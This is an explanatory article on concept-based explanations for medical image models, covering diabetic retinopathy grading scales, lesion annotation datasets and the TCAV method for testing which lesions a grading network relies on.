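# Concept-based explanations in medical imaging: diabetic retinopathy grading and adjustable image search

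## Diabetic retinopathy, its grades and the idea of a concept explanation

A concept-based explanation describes what an image model does in terms that an expert already uses. If an eye doctor asks why a model graded a photograph "severe", the explanation refers to haemorrhages or abnormal vessels, whereas an older method would highlight some of the pixels. Researchers have developed the idea most fully in two clinical settings. In one, neural networks grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In the other, pathologists search an archive for tissue images that resemble their current case, and adjust the search by asking for more or less of a named finding.

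### The disease and the screening programmes

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels bulge, leak and close. In the most advanced stage, the retina is short of blood and grows new, abnormal vessels.

The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Blindness and vision impairment* (2023) reports that 3.9 million people have impaired distance vision or blindness from diabetic retinopathy that care could have prevented or has yet to address. The figure is based on estimates for 2020, and Hindustan Times' *2.2 billion people live with vision loss* reports the same figure from WHO's February 2026 edition.

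Far more people have the disease and still see well. The International Diabetes Federation (IDF) estimates that about 589 million adults had diabetes in 2024 and projects 853 million by 2050. Owens, Gurudas and colleagues (2025), in *IDF Diabetes Atlas*, pooled 42 studies based on retinal imaging and found DR in 23% of people with diabetes and a sight-threatening form in 11%. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of 135 million people with DR and 65 million whose sight is at risk. The pooled rate for any DR had fallen from 27% in the previous period, while the rate for the most advanced stage had risen from 1.4% to 6%. Owens and colleagues warn that differences in study design limit what can be concluded from such trends.

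Early DR causes no symptoms. Laser treatment, injections into the eye and surgery can slow or stop sight loss but cannot restore lost sight, according to *Global perspectives on diabetes*, an article in the IDF's magazine, Diabetes Voice. Health services therefore have to screen people who have noticed nothing wrong. WHO's *Diabetic retinopathy screening* (2020) states that the purpose of screening is to find the people at higher risk of sight-threatening disease early enough to treat them.

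In a typical screening programme, a technician takes a fundus photograph, a colour photograph of the back of the eye, and a trained reader grades it. The grade determines when the patient comes back and whether an ophthalmologist sees them. The United Kingdom gives this work to photographers and graders so that specialists can concentrate on patients who need treatment. The workload is large. WHO's South-East Asia region, for example, aims to regularly screen at least 80% of people with diabetes by 2030, according to *A Global Target on Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a report from the International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness (IAPB). In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) give this workload as a reason for automatic grading, since not everyone with diabetes can be screened if a medical expert must read every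 image.

### Six lesions and five grades

The reader of a fundus photograph looks for lesions, or visible abnormalities. *One Scale, Four Texts* (Rovai and Rovai, 2026) describes six that recur throughout the work on concepts. A microaneurysm is a small red dot where the wall of a capillary bulges, and it is usually the first visible sign. Haemorrhages are bleeds inside the retina, shaped like dots, blots or flames. Hard exudates are yellow deposits of fat leaked from damaged vessels. Soft exudates, better known as cotton wool spots, are pale patches where the nerve-fibre layer has lost its local blood supply. Intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) are capillaries within the retina that have widened or newly formed. Finally, new vessels can grow on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, or elsewhere on the retina.

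These lesions determine the grade. The scale in general use came out of a workshop in April 2002. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO), the older research scale had too many levels and rules for everyday practice, and most physicians did not use it. Wilkinson and colleagues published the simpler scale in 2003 as *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales*. The table below follows the 2017 guideline of the International Council of Ophthalmology (ICO), including its advice for well-resourced health systems. The last row leaves out ICO's additional requirement of the severe findings, which is not in the 2003 text.

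| Grade | Name | What the eye shows | Next examination | Refer to an ophthalmologist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No abnormalities | 1–2 years | No |
| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms only | 6–12 months | No |
| 2 | Moderate | Microaneurysms and other signs, such as haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton wool spots, but less than grade 3 | 3–6 months | Yes |
| 3 | Severe | Any part of the 4-2-1 rule, and no sign of grade 4 | Under 3 months | Yes |
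| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye | Under 1 month | Yes |

Under the 4-2-1 rule, an eye is severe (grade 3) if it meets any one of three criteria: 20 or more haemorrhages in each of the 4 retinal quadrants, venous beading in at least 2 quadrants, or IRMA in at least 1. Venous beading means that a vein alternately widens and narrows along its length. Published texts disagree on some details, including whether the haemorrhage count must be at least 20 or more than 20. An eye with 30 haemorrhages in each of three quadrants and 5 in the fourth is grade 2 if it has no beading or IRMA, while an eye with only a few microaneurysms is grade 3 if it also has IRMA in a single quadrant.

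Moving from grade 1 to grade 2 requires a new type of lesion, while moving from grade 2 to grade 3 can depend on the number and location of haemorrhages. A concept explanation that reports only whether each of the six lesions is present therefore cannot distinguish moderate from severe disease when the number of haemorrhages decides the grade. The six lesions also exclude venous beading, so even a perfect detector of them would miss some of the evidence needed to apply the rule. AAO names venous beading and IRMA as the best predictors of progression to proliferative disease.

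The grade also leaves out macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina that can threaten sight at any grade. ICO assesses it separately. As Rovai and Rovai note, the swelling does not show on a single colour photograph. Hard exudates near the centre may be a sign of it, however.

### From photograph to embedding to grade

Most automatic graders are deep neural networks, and the better of the two that Storås and Sundgaard trained is fairly typical. Its input is a photograph of 620 by 620 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 1.15 million numbers. The first layer computes weighted sums over small patches of the image, and its outputs respond to simple patterns such as edges and spots. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layers before it, and so responds to larger and more complex patterns. Near the end, the network averages over positions in the image to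 produce a list of 1,024 numbers. This list is the embedding, *h*, which can be treated as a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions.

The last layer turns the embedding into a grade. For each grade *k* it holds a list of weights *w*ₖ and a constant *b*ₖ, and it computes a score and then a probability:

*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / [exp(*s*₀) + exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃) + exp(*s*₄)]

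The model's answer is the grade with the highest probability. Storås and Sundgaard began with a network that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs. They then trained it further on fundus photographs with known grades, adjusting the weights in small steps to raise the probability of the correct grade.

The network is trained on photographs and grades from 0 to 4, with no labels for haemorrhages. If it has learned to detect haemorrhages, that information is somewhere in the embedding, probably spread over many of the 1,024 numbers, none of which is labelled. Photographs from which the network extracts similar features lie close together in the embedding space, so a search can find similar images by distance. Photographs with a given lesion may also lie to one side of photographs without it, in which case a direction in the space corresponds to the lesion. Much of the work on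 concepts depends on finding such directions.

Accuracy can be misleading for these graders because most of the photographs show healthy eyes. In the largest collection that Storås and Sundgaard used, 25,810 of 35,126 photographs show no DR, so a program that always answered "none" would be right 73% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy for each of the five grades, and the same program would score 20%. The network of Storås and Sundgaard reached 81.2% accuracy and 62.3% balanced accuracy on their combined test set. It therefore makes many mistakes on the rarer grades, and a clinician has reason to ask why it gave a particular grade.

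### What a heatmap shows and what it leaves out

The usual answer to that question has been a heatmap, a picture that marks the pixels that most affected the prediction. A common way to make one is to calculate how much a slight change in each pixel would change the model's score, and colour the pixels with the largest effect.

The pixels that heatmaps mark on fundus photographs often miss the lesions. Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues, in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, trained a standard network to separate healthy eyes from eyes with moderate or worse disease, and it classified 89.5% of test photographs correctly. They then kept the top few per cent of pixels in each heatmap and compared them with outlines of the lesions in 41 photographs. They measured overlap as the area shared by the two divided by the total area they cover,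 so 1 is a perfect match. Two well-regarded heatmap methods averaged 0.09 and 0.08. With a network trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, the overlap rose to 0.15 and 0.14, but accuracy dropped to 78.4%. Averaging the two networks' predictions kept the higher overlap and brought accuracy back to 89.7%.

The measure is harsh because lesions are small, the photographs had only 224 by 224 pixels, and each method marked the same share of every image however much disease the eye had. Still, a low overlap could mean either that the network used the lesions and the heatmap failed to show it, or that the network relied on something else. A clinician cannot tell which from the heatmap. In healthy eyes there is nothing to colour in, because the reason for grade 0 is the absence of lesions. Boreiko and colleagues concede that their own explanations are less satisfying for healthy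 eyes, which make up most of those examined in a screening programme.

Even a perfectly accurate heatmap would mark a patch of retina without indicating why the patch matters. The patch might contain a haemorrhage, a cotton wool spot and a stretch of vein, any of which could have changed the score. Storås and Sundgaard point out that a heatmap also does not quantify how important the patch is, for instance whether the model would have given the eye grade 2 instead of grade 3 without it. Each heatmap covers only one photograph, so someone who wants to know whether a model generally relies on microaneurysms for grade 1, as it should under the grading scale, would have to look through hundreds of heatmaps and form an impression.

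### Explanations in terms of concepts

A concept, in this literature, is a finding or feature that experts name and recognise in an image. A concept explanation measures how much a model's output depends on such concepts, for example haemorrhages or new vessels. The user chooses the concepts and usually supplies example images or labels for them. The result is a number for each concept, which researchers can calculate over a whole class of images and check against the grading table. If a model's grade 1 predictions turned out to depend mainly on hard exudates, an ophthalmologist would know at once that something was wrong.

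Unlike a heatmap, a concept score does not by itself show where in the eye a finding lies. Concept scores also cover only the concepts that somebody thought to include, and as with venous beading, a list can easily leave something out.

Researchers have used concepts in three ways. The first is to test a trained model for them. Storås and Sundgaard did this with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) and found that new vessels ranked highest of the six lesions for grade 4. The second is to build concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts the lesions and then calculates the grade from those predictions alone. The third is to adjust an image search. In SMILY, a tool from Google researchers, a pathologist moves a slider to get similar tissue images with more or less of a finding such as fused glands.

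The effect of a concept error depends on how the concept is used. Testing a grader for concepts doesn't change its grades, so a wrong concept score misleads whoever is checking the model but doesn't affect the patient's grade. In a bottleneck model, the grade depends on the concept predictions, so a missed lesion can cause the model to grade a proliferative eye as severe. A badly fitted search slider returns unsuitable images, which the pathologist can see and judge directly.

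## How lesion concepts are defined and labelled

Before a model can use a concept such as "haemorrhage", people have to decide which findings to include, define each one, mark it in photographs and turn the marks into labels. Research groups have made these decisions differently, and their choices limit what a concept score can mean.

### Choosing the list and writing the definitions

Wei, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learn to Segment Retinal Lesions and Beyond*, started from the AAO's grading guideline and listed the seven lesions that are each enough to support a particular grade. They then dropped venous beading and IRMA, which are rare and which even ophthalmologists struggle to recognise. They added hard exudates, cotton wool spots and fibrous proliferation (scar-like tissue that grows with new vessels), which point to a grade only indirectly. The final list of eight is practical to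 label, but the haemorrhage count is the only part of the 4-2-1 rule it still covers.

What a photograph can show also limits the list of concepts. In *MAPLES-DR*, Lepetit-Aimon, Boucher and colleagues (2024) relabelled 198 photographs from MESSIDOR, a French collection. They note that a dot haemorrhage looks so much like a microaneurysm that only angiography, which uses a dye to show the blood vessels, can separate the two with certainty. IRMA and new vessels are also hard to tell apart without angiography, where new vessels can be recognised because they leak dye. MAPLES-DR therefore puts IRMA and new vessels in a single class, although they indicate different grades.

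Written definitions leave much to the grader's judgement. *A Benchmark for Studying Diabetic Retinopathy* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents FGADR, a dataset with separate outlines for all six lesions, and defines a microaneurysm as a small red dot that stains on an angiogram. Without an angiogram, a red dot counts as a microaneurysm if the grader believes it is one. A microaneurysm that looks white, with no blood visible inside, counts as a hard exudate. The MAPLES-DR team gave its retina specialists no clinical definitions and relied on their training.

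### Marking the photographs

For FGADR, two resident physicians outlined the lesions in 1,842 photographs and a more senior ophthalmologist checked the outlines. The work took over ten months. Wei and colleagues had 45 ophthalmologists draw ellipses or polygons around lesions, with at least three people assigned to each photograph. In MAPLES-DR, software first marked most of the common lesions and a specialist then corrected the marks, which cut the average time to 22 minutes per photograph. The team deliberately set the software to mark too much, and the specialists erased more than half of the haemorrhage area it marked.

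The annotation tools affected the labels. MAPLES-DR contains an abnormally high number of lesions exactly 10 pixels wide because annotators tended to keep the default brush. Annotators could also raise a photograph's contrast, which made small red lesions easier to spot. Partly as a result, they found enough microaneurysms to give a grade of mild to half of the photographs that MESSIDOR's own clinicians had called healthy. Some of the new microaneurysms may be real lesions that those clinicians missed, but Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues warn that the contrast setting also makes microaneurysms harder to distinguish from haemorrhages and even specks of dust. The annotators also had an "uncertain" label for lesions that were clearly abnormal but hard to name, and they used it for a fair number of bright lesions.

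Datasets also differ in what each outline encloses. According to Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues, FGADR mostly has outlines around large clusters of lesions, whereas the IDRiD and DDR datasets have an outline for each lesion. You can't count individual haemorrhages from a single outline around a cluster.

Wei and colleagues kept only photographs on which a majority of annotators agreed about the grade, then cleaned the lesion marks to comply with the guideline. This left 12,252 photographs, of which they released 1,593. The lesions fit the grades partly because of how the researchers prepared the data, which matters for anyone using it to test a model.

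### From an outline to "present" or "absent"

Most concept methods use one label per lesion for the whole photograph. Let *t*ᵢⱼ be 1 if pixel *i* lies inside an outline of lesion *j*, and 0 otherwise. The label for the photograph is then

*T*ⱼ = max(*t*₁ⱼ, *t*₂ⱼ, …, *t*ₙⱼ)

where *n* is the number of pixels. One marked pixel is enough to make *T*ⱼ equal 1. With six lesions, the photograph becomes a list of six zeros and ones.

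There is a clinical reason to ignore lesion size. Wei and colleagues point out that even a small bleed in front of the retina makes an eye proliferative, so a label based on area would understate its importance. For other findings, the number of lesions matters a great deal, and a present/absent label discards it. In *The relationship of diabetic retinopathy severity scales with frequency and surface area*, Esmaeilkhanian, Liu and colleagues (2023) outlined every lesion in 1,520 eyes and compared the counts across grades. Eyes with moderate disease had 26 haemorrhages on average, eyes with severe disease had 79, and proliferative eyes had 41.

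The counts vary widely within each grade, and they come from an ultra-widefield camera, which covers more of the retina than an ordinary fundus photograph. Even so, they suggest that the discarded number often determines the grade. At least half of the severe eyes had no IRMA and at least half had no venous beading, while the median number of haemorrhages was 109. If spread evenly, that many haemorrhages would put more than 20 in every quadrant.

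The binary label also discards position. It doesn't record the quadrant of a haemorrhage, which the 4-2-1 rule requires, or how far a hard exudate is from the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. That distance matters when checking for macular oedema. Some of this information can be recovered from the original outlines. Rovai and Rovai trained a network to find the fovea and the optic disc, and on test photographs it located the fovea with a median error under 5% of the disc's width.

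### The public datasets and the shortage of severe lesions

Storås and Sundgaard counted the photographs that contain each lesion in four public datasets:

| Dataset | Photographs | Micro-aneurysms | Haemorrhages | Hard exudates | Soft exudates | IRMA | New vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGADR | 1,842 | 1,424 | 1,456 | 1,279 | 627 | 159 | 49 |
| DDR | 757 | 570 | 601 | 486 | 239 | Not labelled | Not labelled |
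| DIARETDB1 | 89 | 80 | 54 | 48 | 36 | Not labelled | Not labelled |
| IDRiD | 81 | 81 | 80 | 81 | 40 | Not labelled | Not labelled |

FGADR is the only one of the four datasets with labels for IRMA and new vessels, and fewer than 3% of its photographs have new vessels marked. A random tenth of FGADR held out for testing would include about five photographs with new vessels, so missing one would lower the measured detection rate by about 20 percentage points.

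One cause of the shortage is that advanced disease is uncommon. In the largest collection that Storås and Sundgaard used for grading, 2% of the photographs are proliferative. Zhou and colleagues tried to compensate by using a grading model to select photographs predicted to be moderate or worse, and about half of the FGADR photographs with outlines are severe or proliferative. But 287 are graded proliferative and only 49 have new vessels marked, so at least 238 proliferative photographs have none marked. Some of these may have been graded proliferative because of bleeding in front of the retina, or because a doctor had already treated the new vessels with a laser. In others, the annotators may have missed the vessels.

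New vessels are easy to miss. *Weakly Supervised Patch Annotation for Improved Screening of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes them as small, irregular and faint, and even harder to see against the bright optic disc. In one of its two sample photographs, the paper's method labelled new vessels on the disc as healthy tissue. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues could not train a satisfactory detector on their few examples, and they discourage others from using their new-vessel labels to evaluate one.

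A much larger set of labels covers common lesions. For *Vision-Language Models Guided Graph Concept Reasoning for Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*, Xu, Luo and colleagues asked ophthalmologists to label 25,848 photographs from the MFIDDR collection, about 14 times as many as FGADR has with outlines. The labels cover microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard and soft exudates, vitreous haemorrhage (bleeding into the gel that fills the eye) and vitreous opacity. They again omit IRMA and new vessels, so they cannot distinguish a proliferative eye whose only advanced sign is new vessels from one with milder disease. Xu and colleagues also generated lesion labels with vision-language models, which process images and text together, but report no figures for agreement between the ophthalmologists.

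### How far experts agree about a lesion

There is little direct evidence on whether two ophthalmologists would mark the same lesions in a fundus photograph. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) compares the marks of an expert and a resident using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two doctors reached fair agreement on one example photograph and disagreed substantially on another. Two examples can't establish a general rate. The comparison was also made pixel by pixel, which is hard on small lesions: two people can mark the same microaneurysm and share few pixels.

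Agreement between two readers on whether a finding is present is the more useful measure for a present/absent label. *A Visual Grounding Benchmark for Retinal OCT with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sectional scans of the retina. Across two readings of 84 scans, the average kappa for presence was 0.55 over 13 findings. For epiretinal membrane, a thin sheet of tissue on the retinal surface, it was 0.37. These figures show that experts following the same protocol can disagree about whether a finding exists as well as about its edges, but they do not carry over to haemorrhages or IRMA because OCT shows different findings from a photograph.

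More is known about agreement on grades. Three retina specialists gave the same DR grade to 122 of the 198 MAPLES-DR photographs, or 62%, and gave three different grades to five. Esmaeilkhanian and colleagues report much better agreement, with a kappa of 0.88, but their graders worked from images with the lesions already outlined. Much of the disagreement about grades may therefore come from differences in spotting the lesions, though this is only a guess because the two studies used different images, scales and measures.

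### One scale in several texts

Even if every lesion were labelled perfectly, the grade would depend on which guideline text was applied. Rovai and Rovai studied this problem in *One Scale, Four Texts*, using the English screening definitions of December 2025, the international scale as published in 2003, the ICO's 2017 table of that scale, and an Italian guideline from 2015.

They described an eye with 24 variables, such as the number of microaneurysms and the distance of an exudate from the fovea. They divided each variable at every threshold used in any of the texts and excluded impossible combinations, which left 1,425,807,360 possible eyes. They wrote each text as a set of rules. Where the wording allowed more than one rule, they kept each version as a separate reading. For example, venous beading "in 2 quadrants" could mean exactly two or at least two. This produced 12 readings of the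 English text, 16 of the 2003 text, 24 of the 2017 table and 48 of the Italian guideline. A program then applied every reading to every possible eye.

Rovai and Rovai count two texts as disagreeing about an eye only if each text leads to the same action under every reading of it and the two texts' actions differ. The test is strict, but it depends on whether they found every reasonable reading, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove they did.

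An eye whose only finding is a hard exudate outside the macula (the central retina) has no retinopathy grade under the English text. Grade R0 requires an eye with no features of DR, and an exudate is such a feature. R1 allows an exudate only if other features are present, and every higher grade requires a lesion that this eye lacks. An experienced grader would presumably choose a sensible grade without noticing the problem, but a program needs a rule. Rovai and Rovai also gave the text and this eye to several language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered R0, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 answered that no grade applied. Such eyes are rare in the annotated photographs, appearing in five of the 757 in DDR.

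The 2003 and 2017 versions of the international scale also differ. Under the 2017 table, every grade from mild to severe requires microaneurysms, so an eye with only a cotton wool spot has no grade. The 2003 text leaves such an eye ungraded only under some readings. The requirement affects 187 DDR eyes that have no marked microaneurysm, and it is unclear how many of them truly have none. An eye with hard exudates in the macula but no retinal thickening has macular oedema under the 2003 text. Under the 2017 table it fits neither category, because "oedema" requires thickening and "no oedema" requires the absence of such exudates. No table can reliably convert 2003 grades to 2017 grades, since eyes with the same 2003 grade can have different 2017 grades.

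Rovai and Rovai tested how much the wording matters in practice by applying the texts to 927 annotated photographs from DDR, DIARETDB1 and IDRiD. Under both the English text and the 2017 table, 570 DDR eyes could be definitely classified as needing referral or not, but the classifications differed for 153 of them (26.8%). This figure assumes that none of the eyes has retinal thickening, which a single colour photograph cannot show. Without that assumption, only 147 eyes could be definitely classified under both texts, and the classifications matched for all of them. The 26.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often English and international graders would disagree in a clinic. The photographs also come from hospitals and show far more disease than photographs from a screening programme would.

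The choice of text also affected models trained on the labels. Rovai and Rovai trained one classifier per text on 310 photographs for which the English, 2017 and Italian texts each determined a label. The classifier trained on English labels matched 92.3% of the English labels on held-out photographs but only 79.7% of the 2017 labels. This difference again depends on assuming no thickening.

### What it means to match the guideline

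Researchers often support a concept-based model by showing that its concepts match the guideline, for instance that microaneurysms matter most for mild disease. They need to name the guideline text and version, and state what they assumed about findings that the photograph cannot show. A model that grades a lone cotton wool spot as moderate disease is consistent with some readings of the 2003 text, but the 2017 table has no grade for that finding alone.

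The labels can also make a model seem to match the guideline better than it does. If annotators edited the lesion labels to fit the grades, as in the dataset of Wei and colleagues, a model can learn the expected pattern from those edits. A model can also use the haemorrhage concept for both moderate and severe eyes, as the guideline suggests, without counting haemorrhages. A stricter test would compare eyes with the same six present/absent labels but different numbers of haemorrhages per quadrant, and check whether the model's grade changes where the 4-2-1 rule requires it to.

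## Testing a finished classifier for concepts with TCAV

A grader trained only on photographs and grades might not use the lesions that define those grades. Researchers can test this after training, without changing the network, if they have some photographs with lesion labels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a popular method for this, and tried it on a DR grader. TCAV finds a direction inside the network that corresponds to a lesion, then checks whether moving a photograph's internal representation in that direction would raise the score for a particular grade.

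### Finding the direction for a lesion

The tester first collects photographs with the lesion, say haemorrhages, and photographs without it. These examples alone define "haemorrhage" for the test. They can come from outside the network's training data, and the tester doesn't need many. Kim and colleagues got plausible results for an everyday object with 30 images per concept.

The tester then picks one layer of the network, feeds in every photograph and records the layer's outputs. This turns photograph *x* into a list of numbers, *a*(*x*). A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets of lists apart, and predicts a haemorrhage when

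*v* · *a*(*x*) + *b* > 0

where *v* holds one weight for each output and *b* is a constant. The points at which the left-hand side equals 0 form a flat boundary between the two sets. The vector *v* is at right angles to this boundary and points towards the photographs with haemorrhages. Scaled to a length of 1, it is the concept activation vector (CAV) for haemorrhages. A quicker way to get a CAV is to subtract the average list for photographs without the lesion from the average list for photographs with it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the various ways of calculating a CAV lead to very similar directions.

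Even if the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, that is weak evidence that the network has learned about haemorrhages. When each photograph is a list of 1,024 or more numbers, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of 45 photographs, including groups picked at random. The classifier's accuracy on photographs that the tester held back is more informative. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) uses this accuracy to judge whether the network encodes a concept at all. The rest of the method addresses the separate question of whether the network uses the concept for its prediction.

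The choice of negative photographs matters too. Eyes with haemorrhages often have hard exudates as well, so a direction fitted to haemorrhages can partly represent exudates. Testers try to prevent this by making other findings equally common in the positive and negative sets. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, for example, fitted a direction for polyps in images of the digestive tract. It included medical instruments in 20 of the 45 images with polyps and 20 of the 45 without, so that the presence of an instrument could not help separate the two sets.

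### From the direction to a score

Let *s*ₖ be the network's score for grade *k* before it converts the scores into probabilities. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for photograph *x*, is

*D*ₖ(*x*) = lim [*s*ₖ(*a*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *s*ₖ(*a*(*x*))] / ε, as ε approaches 0

In words, the tester moves the layer's outputs a tiny distance ε along the CAV and divides the change in the grade's score by that distance. In practice nobody has to take the step, because the same number comes from a dot product:

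*D*ₖ(*x*) = ∇*s*ₖ(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient ∇*s*ₖ lists how fast the score rises or falls with each of the layer's outputs.

Suppose a layer has only three outputs. For one photograph the gradient is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), and the CAV for haemorrhages is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The sensitivity is 0.2 × 0.6 + (−0.1) × 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. A step of 0.01 towards haemorrhages would raise the grade's score by about 0.0044.

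The tester repeats this for a set of photographs that all have grade *k* and calculates the TCAV score:

TCAVₖ = (number of photographs with *D*ₖ(*x*) > 0) / (number of photographs)

If the sensitivity is positive for 40 of 50 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. A TCAV score near 1 means moving towards the concept almost always raises the classifier's score for that grade, and one near 0 means it almost never does. A TCAV score around 0.5 means there is no consistent effect.

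The layer has to come before the final embedding. Each grade's score is a weighted sum of the embedding, so its gradient with respect to the embedding is the same list of weights for every photograph. All 50 sensitivities would then be identical, and the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1.

### Comparing the score with control sets

Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV, so a score means little without a comparison. If *v* is a meaningless direction, the opposite direction −*v* is just as likely, and their scores add up to 1 (ignoring sensitivities of exactly 0). Meaningless directions therefore score 0.5 on average, although a single one can score 0.9 by chance.

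For this reason Kim and colleagues fit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random images as the negative set. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. For example, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras in one layer of a network for everyday images, but it failed this test.

A concept can pass the test with a very small effect. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 500 runs would have a standard error of about 0.009, and an average score of 0.53 would differ significantly from 0.5. The runs also share the same positive photographs, so any oddity in them, such as a yellowish tint from the camera, can push all the scores in the same direction and make a poor concept look consistent.

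*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes a stricter design for models that classify skin lesions. The researchers drew new concept and random images for each of 20 runs. For comparison, they did another 20 runs with a fixed set of random images in place of the concept images. They measured the effect as the difference between the averages of the two sets of runs, corrected for the number of concepts tested, and checked each CAV on a held-out quarter of the images.

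### Why the score counts signs and not sizes

TCAV discards the size of each sensitivity. Suppose lesion A has a sensitivity of 0.44 in 40 of 50 photographs and −0.01 in the other ten, while lesion B has a sensitivity of 0.001 in all 50. Lesion B gets a score of 1 and lesion A gets 0.8, although A has a far larger effect on the grade in most photographs. A high rank therefore means that the direction of a lesion's effect is consistent, not that the lesion matters more than the others.

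Kim and colleagues count only the sign of each sensitivity because this gives one easily interpreted number for a whole class, though they mention that a tester could use the sizes as well. Counting signs also makes some scores unstable, because a photograph with a sensitivity close to 0 can switch from counting as 1 to counting as 0 when the CAV shifts slightly. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that the variance of a CAV is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random images used to fit it. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stopped falling as more images were added, which they attribute largely to photographs with sensitivities near 0. They warn that a tester might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next for the same model and concept.

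As a remedy, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random images among many modest-sized runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues object that this makes each run's CAV noisier. They would instead fit one CAV to all the images and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one, Φ(α*D*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how steeply the count rises. With α = 5, a sensitivity *D* of 0.44 counts as 0.99, while sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.52 and 0.48. A small shift in the CAV then causes only a small change in the score. Wenkmann and Garreau ran their experiments on everyday images, tables and text, so it is unclear how large the problem is for fundus photographs.

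### The first test on a retinopathy grader

Before applying TCAV to retinal images, Kim and colleagues tried it on networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption written on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions at test time to see how much each network depended on them. If accuracy held up, the network was using the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed these results. Fifty people who saw heatmaps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

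The team then tested an existing network that grades DR from 0 to 4. The concepts included microaneurysms and scars from pan-retinal laser treatment, which doctors use against proliferative disease. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the findings that doctors associate with that grade and a low score to one that they do not use to diagnose it. This is reassuring, but laser scars are an awkward concept because they show that somebody has already diagnosed and treated the eye. A grader that relies on them is partly recognising an earlier diagnosis.

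The grade 1 result fitted the guideline less well. Microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did a concept labelled HMA. The paper defines HMA only as "aneurysms", but in retinal grading the abbreviation usually covers both haemorrhages and microaneurysms. HMA was more common in grade 2 eyes than in grade 1 eyes, and the network often graded mild disease as moderate. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

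Kim and colleagues suggest that the HMA score makes the over-grading easier to interpret. The score is consistent with the over-grading but can't establish its cause. The TCAV score for grade 1 shows only that moving towards HMA raises the grade 1 score, which by itself would make the network more likely to answer "mild". Over-grading occurs if HMA raises the grade 2 score by more. Suppose a small step towards HMA adds 0.1 to the grade 1 score and 0.3 to the grade 2 score. The probabilities then shift towards grade 2. If the step instead adds 0.3 to the grade 1 score and 0.1 to the grade 2 score, they shift towards grade 1, yet the TCAV score for grade 1 is the same in both cases. A more direct test would take the mild eyes that the network graded as moderate and measure how the difference *s*₂ − *s*₁ changes in the direction of HMA.

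### Six lesions tested on one grader

Storås and Sundgaard tested the better of their two networks, a Densenet-121, more fully. They fitted directions for all six common lesions, using 45 photographs with the lesion and 45 without, drawn at random from the four datasets with lesion outlines. They balanced the other lesions between the two sets and generated 20 negative sets for each lesion. They read out the last block before the prediction layer. Because of limited computer memory, they calculated the scores on 50 randomly chosen test photographs per grade, and they kept only concepts that passed a t-test at the 5% level.

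Lesions are small, so the researchers worried that a CAV fitted to whole photographs might pick up something else. They made a second version of the concept images, cropped to the area around the lesions. The results did not differ significantly, so they judged the full photographs good enough and continued with them. They acknowledge that the minimum crop size could also explain the result. Crops had to be at least 520 by 520 pixels, which removed almost nothing from low-resolution photographs. The comparison therefore does not show whether the CAVs represent the lesions or other features of the same photographs.

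The highest-ranked lesions were mostly the ones the grading scale would suggest:

| Grade | Lesions with the highest TCAV scores | Comparison with the grading scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microaneurysms | The only lesion that the scale allows at this grade |
| 2 | IRMA first, with soft exudates and microaneurysms also high | IRMA normally indicates grade 3 |
| 3 | Microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates, soft exudates and IRMA | All plausible, but the number of haemorrhages remains untested |
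| 4 | New vessels first, then hard exudates and haemorrhages | New vessels are enough for this grade |

IRMA unexpectedly ranked first at grade 2. Storås and Sundgaard found IRMA in several grade 2 photographs, so they thought it reasonable that the network had come to associate the two. They add that the high score may partly explain why the network graded several severe eyes as moderate. The objection to the HMA explanation also applies here, because the TCAV score for grade 2 does not show whether IRMA raises the network's score for grade 3 more than its score for grade 2.

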